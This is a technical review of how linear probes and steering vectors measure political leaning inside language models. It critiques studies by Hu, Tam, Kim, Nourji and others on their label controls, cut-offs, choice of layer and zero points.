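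Both of these designs assume a single left-right axis. Hu and colleagues argue that one axis can mix up separate things, citing France's National Front, which people usually describe as far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. They therefore fitted directions for four dimensions taken from an online political quiz. With the left pole given first, these are economic (equality to markets), diplomatic (globalism to nationalism), civil (liberty to authority), and social (progress to tradition).

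No existing dataset has labels of this kind, so Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o generate one. They collected 970 headlines on 17 topics, such as taxes, immigration and abortion, from AllSides, a website that compares news coverage across the political spectrum. For each headline, they told GPT-4o to pretend to be an assistant with a given leaning and to support a given concept, and it wrote a statement for each side. This produced about 10,000 statements. One headline was about stocks soaring while people's outlook on the economy remained bleak. The left-leaning statement criticized how unevenly the benefits of growth were shared and called for stronger government intervention, while the right-leaning one linked the same disparity to government policies.

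The main advantage of this design is that both statements in a pair concern the same headline, so a probe can't tell them apart by topic. With tweets, a probe can do well partly because Democrats write more about voting rights and Republicans more about the border. The drawback is that the direction captures how GPT-4o portrays each position, including any phrasing habits it has when playing a conservative or a progressive. The headlines also came mainly from American news, which the researchers think may be why steering failed on some subjects, such as health care.

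The definitions also cause problems. In the word lists behind the statements, "regulation" counts as left on the economic dimension and right on the civil one. But the civil topics include guns, where Americans usually associate regulation with the left. This mismatch may be one reason logistic regression was least accurate on the civil dimension in all eight models. In Llama3-8B, it classified 91.6% of civil statements correctly, compared with 99.1% of diplomatic ones.

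Hu and colleagues compared the fitted directions with one another to show that the dimensions are worth separating. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. They interpret this as early layers mixing left and right and later layers separating them. However, these directions came from the principal-component method, which classified statements much less accurately than logistic regression, so the 0.85 may partly reflect something else the two sets of statements have in common.

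### Which token and which layer

Researchers favour the last token because each token's activation in these models can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole text. Keeping only the last token's activations also saves space. Tam's full set of activations took up about 6.6 terabytes, while the last-token vectors took up about 50 gigabytes.

The last token can affect the result. Congressional tweets often end with a shortened link, so unless the researcher strips links out, the activation may come from a fragment of a web address. Earlier words still influence it through attention, but the model is mainly predicting the rest of the link. When Hu and colleagues used their directions for classification, they avoided this problem by adding "The leaning is" after each statement. Of the three additions they tested on economic statements, this one improved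 accuracy most. It also changes what the activation represents, because the model is about to name a political leaning. A probe that does well at that point may not show that the model represents the leaning when it simply reads or writes a text. The prompts Kim and colleagues used end with "that", just before the model speaks for the politician.

The political signal is weak in early layers and strong from the middle on. In Tam's results, AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 in layers 0 to 4 and from 0.67 to 0.89 in layers 5 to 13. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and rose slowly to 0.945 by the last layer. From layer 14, the directions from different cross-validation runs were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 or more (1 means the same direction). Kim and colleagues found many heads in layers 10 to 20 with correlations of around 0.8. The usual explanation is that early layers handle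 individual words and very late ones mostly affect fluency, and *Steering Towards Fairness* uses this reasoning to choose layers 8 to 24 of its models.

A researcher who only wants to read the signal could use the final layer, where Tam's AUC was highest. Tam chose layer 18 for steering, although its AUC was about 0.01 lower. A change at the final layer has no later layers to spread through, and at layer 14 the representation has only just become stable.

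Researchers must also choose whether to probe attention heads or the residual stream. Zhang defends using heads by arguing that they play a large part in tracking context and perspective. Tam prefers the residual stream because it includes what the heads and the feed-forward networks have contributed up to that layer. The amount of labelled data also affects the choice. A residual-stream probe for Llama has 4,096 weights, which are easy to fit with 190,491 tweets but much harder to fit with 552 lawmakers. A probe on a single head needs only about 128 weights, but the researcher then has to choose among a thousand heads.

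### Which fitting method

At layer 18, the difference of means gave Tam an AUC of 0.715, far below the 0.935 from logistic regression. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the partisan representation has more than one dimension. It may, but the gap doesn't establish this, because the logistic probe is also a single direction. In the four-tweet example, one direction separated the parties perfectly while the difference of means reached only 0.75, because topics varied far more than parties did. Real tweets cover many topics, so topic variation probably lowered the difference-of-means score here too.

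Other concepts show the same pattern. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods on compassion and honesty. For compassion, where the classes separated well, the two directions were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80. The choice of method therefore matters most when the concept is hard to separate from the rest of the text.

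Hu and colleagues ran the widest comparison. For each model and dimension, they took the accuracy on held-out statements at the best layer, then averaged the accuracies across the four dimensions.

| Model | Logistic regression | Difference of means | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 92.8% | 74.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama3-3B | 94.5% | 74.3% | 53.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 96.5% | 92.3% | 84.3% |
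| Gemma-1B | 91.8% | 64.4% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 94.9% | 87.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 91.5% | 83.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 89.5% | 54.4% |

Logistic regression performed best in every model, by a wider margin in the smaller ones. The researchers attribute the principal component's poor results to the method being unsupervised. The principal component is the direction along which the pairs vary most, which need not be the political one.

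But the comparison is not quite fair to the two weaker methods. Logistic regression learns its own cut-off, the constant *b*. For the other two, the researchers predicted left or right from the sign of the score, which puts the cut-off at zero. If two right-leaning statements score 5.3 and 5.2 and two left-leaning ones score 4.9 and 4.8, the order is perfect and the AUC is 1, but every score is positive, so the accuracy is only 50%. Some of the figures near 50% may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off. For example, the difference of means scored 51.0% in Gemma-1B on the diplomatic dimension but 89.9% on the economic one. Tam's comparison used AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is better evidence that logistic regression finds a better direction and not just a better cut-off.

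The direction that classifies best may not be the best one to steer with. In the four-tweet example, adding (1, 0) to the Democratic tweet about health care turns (2.5, 4) into (3.5, 4), which is the Republican tweet on the same topic. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead gives (3.3, 3.4). This raises the score from −0.4 to 0.6, so the probe now classifies the tweet as clearly right-wing, but the result matches neither party's tweets because the second number, which depended only on the topic, has also changed. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered attention heads with the difference of means. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B's answer on inherited wealth with a first principal component, although that method had classified only 54.4% of statements correctly in the same model.

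## Checking what the probe has learned

A probe can predict political labels accurately without detecting ideology. Kim and colleagues' prompts contain a lawmaker's name and little else, so their probes may pick up party membership, a general reputation or a memorised DW-NOMINATE score, since Llama 2's training data probably included these public scores. A probe trained on tweets may rely on each party's favourite topics and slogans, or on the habits of individual members. All of these correlate with ideology in the training data, so testing on held-out items from the same source can't show whether the probe relies on them or on ideology. Researchers instead change the labels, the prompts or the material, and check whether the results change as they would if the probe detected ideology.

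### Replacing the labels

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels while keeping the activations the same. Kim and colleagues randomly reassigned the 552 voting scores among the lawmakers and refitted the probes. If the method is sound, the correlation should fall to about chance. A high correlation would mean that information about the test items had leaked into the training, or that picking the best of many heads can produce a high correlation from noise alone.

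They also tried two transformations of the real scores. Cubing a score changes the distances between lawmakers but keeps their order. The other, sin(10*y*), goes up and down about three times as the score goes from −1 to 1, so two lawmakers with similar voting records can get quite different labels. If attention heads held enough information to fit any systematic label, the probes would do well on these labels too.

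| Labels | Llama 2, best head | Mistral, best head | Vicuna, best head | Share of label variance explained, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 | 0.821 |
| Cubed scores | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 | 0.613 |
| Sine of scores | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.298 |
| Random permutation | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 | 0.019 |

The random labels give about 0.15 rather than zero, probably because each figure comes from the best of 1,024 heads. With 276 lawmakers in each half, the average of two chance correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the highest of 1,024 independent draws would typically be about 0.14.

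This check is easy to pass because random labels have no pattern that carries over from one lawmaker to another. No probe can predict them for held-out lawmakers, whatever it learned from the real labels. Even a probe that detected only party would pass.

The transformed labels don't rule out a party detector either. A Democrat at −0.4 gets a sine label of 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96, so party alone predicts part of the sine label. That may be why the correlation stays above 0.5. A party detector could also produce the result for cubed scores. For four lawmakers at −0.7, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, a probe that always predicts the party average explains 86% of the variance in the original scores but only 58% after cubing, which is close to the drop from 82% to 61% in Llama 2.

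Kim and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can fit curved relationships. The best correlation rose from 0.854 to 0.855 in Llama 2 and from 0.861 to 0.872 in Vicuna, and fell from 0.846 to 0.838 in Mistral. These small changes support the idea that the information lies along a direction, because a large gain would have counted against it. They have no bearing on whether the information is ideology, party or reputation.

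### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a more demanding test with random labels. They studied probes that identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

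A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

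Each lawmaker appears only once in Kim and colleagues' data, so a probe has no repeated items to memorise. Tam's probe uses tweets, and a member of Congress may have posted hundreds of them. A control task would assign each member a random party, use it for all of that member's tweets, and test the probe on tweets by the same people that were left out of training. If the control AUC came close to the real one of 0.935, the probe could be recognising authors by their habits, such as Rand Paul's yearly Festivus message. Another check would be to hold out every tweet by some of the members and test on those. Tam mentions neither check when describing the cross-validation.

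Later researchers have questioned how to interpret selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe, which reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They attributed the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. But activations identify the word, and the random tag depends only on the word, so activations that make words easy to identify can also lower selectivity.

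Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy. But they now often design controls around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. States from earlier positions in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

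For lawmakers, the probe may be detecting only party. A control for this would shuffle voting scores among members of the same party. A probe that detects only party would predict the shuffled scores as well as the real ones, while a probe that also tracks differences within a party would do clearly worse on the shuffled scores. None of the label checks by Kim and colleagues distinguishes these two cases.

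Surface features need a separate control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, requires both a random-label control and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of items. For congressional tweets, the equivalent would be a classifier that only counts words, hashtags and links. If that classifier matched the probe's AUC of 0.935, the probe's score would be no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

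Prompt wording is another possible source of error. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël kept the task text the same and combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use. Two directions built from the same wording but different halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while the average between different wordings was 0.37. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82, depending on which of three pairs of wordings was used. Even a direction built to contain no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the two classes of test items differed in surface form.

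These directions were differences of means from a small set of prompts, so the figures may not hold for a regression on hundreds of lawmakers. The concern still applies, because Kim and colleagues fitted their probes with a single template.

### The same names without the politics

Nourji's thesis at Brown University repeated the lawmaker experiment with a second prompt. Nourji kept the names and voting scores from the 116th Congress but asked the model to reverse the characters in each name and output nothing else, then fitted new probes to the activations. If the political signal arose only when a model prepared to speak for a politician, these probes should have failed.

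| Model | Best head, political statement | Best head, name reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.881 | 0.682 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.692 |

They did not fail, so most of the signal seems to come from the name. The reversal figures are also close to the 0.75 that a perfect party detector would reach in an evenly divided legislature, although Nourji didn't test whether party explains them. The correlations fell to about zero with shuffled labels, so fitting many probes doesn't explain the reversal result.

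Kim and colleagues describe their probes as detecting the political perspective that a model adopts. Nourji's result fits a more modest description, that the probes detect what the model associates with a person, whether or not it is about to write as that person. The correlations are still higher with the political prompt in all three models. Nourji suggests further controls that hold party constant or use the names of people who aren't politicians.

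### Moving the probe to new material

If a probe has learned only the voting scores of particular lawmakers, it should fail on anything that has no voting record. Kim and colleagues tested this with 400 American news outlets. They changed the prompt to "[outlet] reported that", recorded the activations, and applied the 32 best lawmaker probes without retraining. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, where at least three analysts (one each from the left, centre and right) rate each article.

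The correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Memorised DW-NOMINATE scores can't explain this, because news outlets don't have any, and a probe that relied on them would have produced correlations near zero. The probe could still rely on memorised reputations, because the prompt consists mostly of a well-known name, and Fox News has a political reputation just as a senator does. These results are evidence of a direction shared by politicians and outlets, but that direction could represent a reputation for conservatism as easily as conservative content.

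A test on anonymous text would avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues came closest when they scored essays token by token, but they judged the scores by eye and left a systematic evaluation for later work.

They also applied the Llama 2 probes to 411 political parties worldwide, using left-right scores from the Manifesto Project, a research group that analyses election programmes. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was much higher in some countries whose politics English-language text covers heavily: 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom. In some other countries it was weak or even negative. A negative correlation means that the probe tended to place left-wing parties to the right of right-wing ones. The figures for individual countries are uncertain because each probably has only a handful of parties. Still, a direction learned from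 American data may not mean the same thing in another party system.

Nourji fitted the European Parliament probes directly to European members, so they show that the activations contain a left-right order for those members, but not that the American direction recovers it. These probes also generalised less well than the American ones. The gap between training and held-out correlations was 0.075 to 0.169 for the European members and 0.010 to 0.023 for the American lawmakers.

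Nourji ranked all of a model's heads by how well they predicted American scores, and again by how well they predicted European ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the model. Rankings from different American Congresses correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, while rankings from the name-reversal prompt correlated with those from the political prompts at only 0.48 to 0.62. The same heads thus carry political information about both groups. But two probes on the same head can point in quite different directions, so Nourji could next score the European members with the American probes unchanged.

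Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test across languages. It would fit a probe on English statements and apply it, without retraining, to translations of other statements, so that any drop in accuracy could be attributed to the language. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Bias Beyond Borders*. They argue that political directions don't line up across languages, and they map each language's activations onto the English ones before steering. This made steering more consistent than using a separate direction for each language. But they measured changes in the models' answers and didn't report how well an English probe classifies statements in other languages. The improvement in steering suggests that the directions differ, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a probe would lose without the mapping.

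### When left and right get mixed up

A probe may detect real political content but combine issues that should be measured separately. Suppose a probe adds a party's scores on economic policy and civil authority with equal weight, and right-wing positions are positive on both. A party with left-wing economics (−1) and strict policing (+1) gets a total of 0, the same as a party with moderate views on both. The probe would look accurate on American lawmakers, who are usually on the same side of both issues, but would fail on parties that are left-wing on one and right-wing on the other.

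Left-wing directions may reasonably resemble one another, but they shouldn't closely match right-wing ones. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, Llama3-8B failed this check at layer 8, where the direction for economic equality resembled the one for civil authority, and passed it at layer 28. Probing an early layer therefore carries a greater risk of confusing left and right.

They then tested whether the mixing matters in practice. As a baseline, they trained one probe on a single left-right axis, ignoring the four dimensions. It did well on held-out statements that GPT-4o wrote in the same way as the training data, but its accuracy fell on statements based on the political quiz 8values and on Rate Your Bias, a test from the news site AllSides. The probes for separate dimensions stayed accurate on those statements.

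The new statements were not entirely independent of the training data, though. Hu and colleagues had taken their definitions of the four dimensions from 8values and their headlines from AllSides. In one comparison, each specialised probe was also tested only on statements from its own dimension, while the single-axis score was an average over all four. Using the probes this way requires someone to decide beforehand whether a statement is about, say, economics or civil authority. But the researchers also tested every probe on all the new statements, which removes that advantage.

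### Why 64.4% and 0.945 can't be subtracted

Tweets without political content can't fully explain the gap between the model's 64.4% accuracy in naming the party and the probe's AUC of 0.945. Tam acknowledges that the two metrics measure different things, and a badly placed cut-off could explain the whole gap.

A misplaced cut-off lowers accuracy but not AUC. For example, a model shown 1,000 tweets from each party might give "Republican" a higher probability for every Republican tweet than for any Democratic one, but exceed 50% for only 288 of the Republican tweets. With a 50% cut-off, it would label all 1,000 Democratic tweets and 288 Republican ones correctly, for an accuracy of 1,288 / 2,000 = 64.4%. Its AUC would still be 1, because every Republican tweet ranks above every Democratic one. In this case, the model's answer probabilities would contain all the information needed to tell the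 two parties' tweets apart, and the probe would have uncovered nothing hidden.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found something similar when testing models on logic problems. One model gave the same verdict on all 1,200 problems and so scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. But the margin between its probabilities for the two verdicts ranked the problems with an AUC of 0.880. Adding four worked examples to the prompt mainly moved the cut-off and changed the ranking much less.

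A fair comparison scores the probe and the model's outputs on the same metric, as *Inside-Out* (2025) does with output probabilities in its study of hidden factual knowledge. Ranking the tweets by the probability the model gives to "Republican" would produce an AUC to compare with the probe's. Another option is to convert the probe's result into accuracy. The two parties' average probe scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart, so if both sets of scores followed normal curves of equal width, the best cut-off would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. The gap between the probe and the model's outputs would then be about 19 percentage points, but the model's own cut-off could still account for some or all of it. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUC together with accuracy at a fixed cut-off and at the best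 one, which makes the effect of the cut-off easy to see.

Even with matching metrics, the probe has an advantage because it was trained on labelled tweets, while the model was given no examples. Some of the remaining difference may come from that training. Real gaps between a model's internal representations and its outputs can exist, but they may be small. On the logic problems, a probe trained on other types of problem reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the larger model Qwen3-4B's own answers. On the 82 problems that Qwen3-4B got wrong, the probe was correct 63.4% of the time.

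## Scoring the model's own answers

Researchers have no political labels for a model's own answers, so they can't check a probe's score for an answer as they would for a held-out tweet. Tam and, separately, Kim and colleagues used probes to score models' answers and got averages on the conservative side of zero, even though the models' text was balanced or liberal. How to interpret these averages depends on what a score of zero means.

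### A Republican score and a balanced answer

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave 84 prompts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some prompts were about contested subjects, such as abortion, and others were about everyday ones, such as cooking a steak or buying a car. For each prompt, Tam took an activation at layer 18 and scored it along the party direction fitted to congressional tweets, where positive scores are Republican.

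| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.5 | 1.253 | 1.753 |
| Instruction-tuned | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.399 |

The tuned model's text was consistently balanced, while the base model often took sides. Tam concludes that alignment training, the further training meant to make a model helpful and safe, compresses the partisan signal without removing the internal direction behind it.

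The tuned model's scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side. This is odd because questionnaires usually place such models on the left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which tested seven models including Llama 3.1, found that larger models were further towards the libertarian left.

Tam's reference points make a literal reading even harder to accept. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086, so the average prompt, even with those about steaks and cars included, scored as more Republican than the average Republican tweet. If the parties' averages are 1.94 standard deviations apart, as Tam found in *The Amplifying Mirror*, one standard deviation is 0.166 / 1.94, or about 0.086. A score of 0.169 is then about one standard deviation above the Republican average, higher than roughly 85% of Republican tweets, although no reader would place the model's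 even-handed replies there.

### What makes up the 0.169

Tam also rejects the literal reading, and used a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets to split the score into three parts:

*h* · *ω* = *b* · *ω* + Σ *zᵢ*(*dᵢ* · *ω*) + *e* · *ω*

The parts come from the autoencoder's constant, its features, and the error *e*, which is what the autoencoder does not reproduce. Each feature contributes its strength multiplied by the component of its direction along the party direction *ω*.

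| Part of the score | Average over 84 prompts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |

The features' share is a small difference between two larger sums. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score right by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it left by 0.191.

Feature 32143 contributed most to the score on every prompt except the one about steak. Its strength averages 1.2 and its direction has a component of 0.027 along *ω*, so it adds about 0.03 to a score. The tweets that activate it most cover subjects as different as the withdrawal from Afghanistan, Chinese military spending and fentanyl, but they share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 that Tam examined. Tam infers that the feature detects a formal register that alignment training encourages.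 In this view, it pushes the score right only because Republicans in the tweet data used that register more often.

This explanation is plausible, and a researcher could easily test it by asking the tuned model to reply in one casual sentence and checking whether the score drops by about 0.03.

The feature may still matter less than Tam's figures suggest. Tam attributes 79.4% of the features' total to it, but that total is small because large opposing contributions nearly cancel out. The feature supplies about 14% of the rightward contributions and 19% of the overall 0.169. Any other group of rightward features adding up to 0.03 would account for the same share of the total.

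Tam's other evidence against a political reading is that, in the tuned model, none of the 84 prompts activated the five features that had responded to one party's political content in the tweets. In the base model, some prompts did. A prompt that mentioned the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, activated the feature for attacks on the administration. Six prompts activated another feature, which had responded most strongly to tweets about social justice. Three were about abortion, the American Civil Liberties Union and Planned Parenthood, and the other three were about breakfast, retirement savings and car buying.

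These five features are inactive, so the tuned model's score doesn't come from them. The score may still have political content, because about 64 other features contribute to each score and Tam describes only a few of them. A feature that detects attacks on a president is also unlikely to activate on a short, neutral prompt, whatever the model's leanings.

### The constant can't be the average tweet

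The largest part of the score, the constant, is also the hardest to explain. Tam treats it as the centre of the autoencoder's training data, so that 0.114 would be the position of the average congressional tweet. The party averages rule this out if all the figures use the same scale. If a share *p* of the tweets is Republican, the overall average is

0.080*p* − 0.086(1 − *p*)

This can't exceed 0.080, even if every tweet is Republican. An average of 0.114 would require *p* to be about 1.2, which is impossible.

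The constant need not equal the average, though. An autoencoder learns it together with the features, and averaging the decomposition over all the tweets gives

average score = constant + average feature contribution + average error

Suppose the tweets are split evenly between the parties, so that their average score is about −0.003. The constant adds 0.114 to the scores of both tweets and prompts, so the features and error must average about −0.117 on tweets, compared with about +0.055 on prompts. The whole gap of 0.172 therefore comes from the features and the error, and the formal-writing feature could account for no more than a fifth of it.

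The figures may also be on different scales. The two party averages are almost symmetrical around zero, as they would be if someone had first subtracted the average over all tweets. Weighted by the number of tweets, they would cancel exactly if 52% of the tweets were Republican. If the subtracted average was 0.114, the parties' original averages would be about 0.028 and 0.194, and the tuned model's 0.169 would fall between them.

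| Assumption | Average Democratic tweet | Average Republican tweet | Tuned model's distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures on one scale | −0.086 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Party averages centred by 0.114 | 0.028 | 0.194 | 0.058 |

The second assumption fits Tam's account much better. Under it, the model would still be on the Republican side, but by only a third as much, and the formal-writing feature could explain over half of the remaining gap. Publishing the tweets' average score before centring would show which assumption is right.

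### Reading the base model's scores

Tam bases the claim about compression on the finding that the base model's range is more than four times as wide as the tuned model's. But Tam fitted the probe only to the tuned model. The base model's scores along the probe's direction have no established political meaning until someone shows that the direction also separates Democratic and Republican text in the base model's activations.

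The size of the scores is a reason for doubt. The standard deviation is about 0.086, so the base model's highest score is almost 14 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, and its lowest is nearly five below the average Democratic one. Centring would move these figures by little more than one standard deviation. A prompt is unlikely to be that much more partisan than a politician's tweet. The base model's activations on these prompts probably vary along this direction for other reasons, such as format or topic. They may also be more spread out in every direction. Measuring the spread along random directions in both models would test this.

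Directions sometimes carry over from one version of a model to another. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the same base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The direction that separated true from false statements was very similar in both versions and worked when moved between them. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the versions. The tuned model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's refusal direction had little effect in the tuned model.

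Tam's comparison depends on a direction from the tuned model also working in the base model, as it did in both of these cases. However, the refusal result comes from steering, and a direction can change what a model writes without giving scores that are comparable across models. Tam's steering experiments, in which policy features changed the base model's text, have the same limitation.

Across the 84 prompts, 706 different autoencoder features were active in the base model and only 244 in the tuned model. On each prompt, the two models shared an average of about 18 of their 64 active features. Tam takes this as a sign of how much alignment training changes the model's processing. But if the autoencoder was trained only on the tuned model's activations, some of the base model's variety could come from a poor fit. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on a base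 model could reconstruct the tuned model's activations. That is encouraging, but here the transfer would be from the tuned model to the base model.

### Scoring essays token by token

Tam's scores come from prompts, while Kim and colleagues scored the text that models generated. They had Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna write about nine disputed topics, including gun control, climate change and free speech, without giving them a political persona. Ten prompts per topic, such as requests for an overview or a summary of the debate, produced 90 essays per model. After each new token, they applied the weights fitted to lawmakers' voting scores to the activations of each of the 96 most predictive attention heads, so a 200-token essay gives 19,200 scores.

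| Model | Average score | Standard deviation | Average divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.143 | 0.649 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 | 0.054 | 0.349 | 0.15 |
| Vicuna | 0.048 | 0.356 | 0.13 |

Positive scores are conservative, and the researchers cautiously suggest that Mistral may skew conservative. Its average is almost three times Llama 2's, but its scores also vary almost twice as much, so the models differ much less relative to that variation. The averages are also less precise than the huge number of scores suggests, because tokens in the same essay are closely related and each model wrote only 90 essays.

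Kim and colleagues also report that all three models write liberal-sounding text without steering. GPT-4o rated statements by each model on a scale from 1 to 7, and the unsteered ones averaged below 4, on the liberal side of the midpoint.

The paper describes the scale in both directions, so it is unclear whether an average below 4 is liberal or conservative. In the prompt for GPT-4o, 1 is strongly conservative and 7 is strongly liberal, and slides from a talk by Kim and colleagues give the same scale for the human raters. On that scale, an average below 4 would be conservative and would agree with the probe. But an appendix and a diagram in the paper describe 1 as liberal and 7 as conservative.

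The steering results show which version applies to the reported averages. Ratings rose as the researchers steered the models to the right. In the sample texts, Llama 2 defined marriage as between a man and a woman when steered right and defended same-sex couples' right to marry when steered left. Higher ratings must therefore mean more conservative text, so either the researchers reversed the scores after collecting them or the printed prompt is wrong. This means an average below 4 is liberal and does conflict with the probe.

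All three models show this mismatch: their average scores are positive, but their statements sound liberal. Mistral differs only in the size of its score. Since the mismatch is in the same direction in every model, it suggests a common cause in the measurement, much as the constant in Tam's decomposition raises every score equally.

One possible cause is that the scores and ratings describe different texts. The probe scored essays that mostly answered requests for information, while GPT-4o rated statements of opinion that began "Regarding [issue], I believe that". A model could easily give both sides in an overview and then take a liberal position when it has to complete "I believe that". The check against human raters was also limited to 21 texts, all by Llama 2.

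Averaging over tokens could also hide a clear position. Mistral's essay on abortion sets out both sides and then calls the right to choose "a fundamental human right". A human reader would probably take that sentence as the essay's position, but the average gives it the same weight per token as everything before it. The average also depends on how long each side's arguments are. Suppose an essay has 60 tokens of liberal arguments, each scoring −0.4, and 100 tokens of conservative ones, each scoring 0.4. Its average is (100 × 0.4 − 60 × 0.4) / 160 = 0.1, which is conservative, although the conservative side may just have taken more words to explain.

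The zero point may also be off. Kim and colleagues fitted their probes to prompts about named politicians, where zero corresponds roughly to the middle of the voting scale. Activations from the middle of an essay differ from those in many nonpolitical ways, and if the difference has a component along the probe's direction, it shifts every score. Rating the same 90 essays that the probe scored would help separate these explanations. If essays with higher scores also received more conservative ratings, but the scores were too high throughout, the zero point would probably be the cause.

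### Choosing a zero point

An activation in which every number is zero always gets a score of zero, but that doesn't make it politically neutral. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from this origin, and that the typical level of a behaviour in a model is usually not "none". They therefore measure from a reference activation *v*₀. For a direction of length 1, the score becomes

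*s* = *ω* · (*h* − *v*₀)

Choosing *v*₀ means deciding what counts as the middle. The cut-off of a logistic probe could serve as *v*₀, but it comes from the tweets, so it has the same problem as the tweet averages when the probe is applied to other material.

The reference texts should resemble the answers under study, because a change of format can make a probe much less accurate. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes to plain true and false statements, then tested them on prompts that also asked the model to judge whether a statement was correct. Probes for arithmetic still worked fairly well, but those for factual statements often did much worse. On the simpler factual tasks, the directions fitted with and without the instruction were almost unrelated. But directions fitted under differently worded instructions were very similar. A probe fitted to bare tweets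 may likewise measure something different when the model is answering a request.

Some of Tam's prompts have no political subject, so they provide a partial check for the effect of format. If the tuned model's scores for breakfast and retirement savings average about the same as those for abortion, most of the 0.169 doesn't reflect a position on abortion. Subtracting the non-political average would remove whatever all the prompts share. It wouldn't set a perfectly neutral zero point, because everyday topics can have partisan associations too.

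Matched left and right answers to the same question would give a better reference. Phan and colleagues use such pairs to train models to write more evenly. For each request, their judge model sees one answer written to be left-wing and one written to be right-wing, and places the model's response on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. A researcher could do the same with a probe. If *s*ₗ and *s*ᵣ are the scores of the left and right answers, the position of the model's own answer is

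position = (*s* − (*s*ₗ + *s*ᵣ)/2) / ((*s*ᵣ − *s*ₗ)/2)

The left answer is then at −1 and the right answer at +1. Suppose their raw scores are 0.10 and 0.26 and the model's answer scores 0.169 (these numbers are invented). The midpoint is 0.18 and half the gap is 0.08, so the model's answer is at about −0.14, slightly to the left. With the average tweets as references instead, the same raw score gives about +2.1, roughly twice as far from the middle as the average Republican tweet. The autoencoder's constant cancels out in both cases, but an effect of formal writing cancels out only if the reference answers are written in the same style as the model's.

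The reference answers can come from outside the model. Its activations depend only on the tokens so far, so an answer inserted where its reply would go produces the same activations as if the model had generated it. The model can also write the same essay twice, once as a typical Democrat and once as a typical Republican. This keeps the style close to its own, but the references reflect its stereotypes of both parties.

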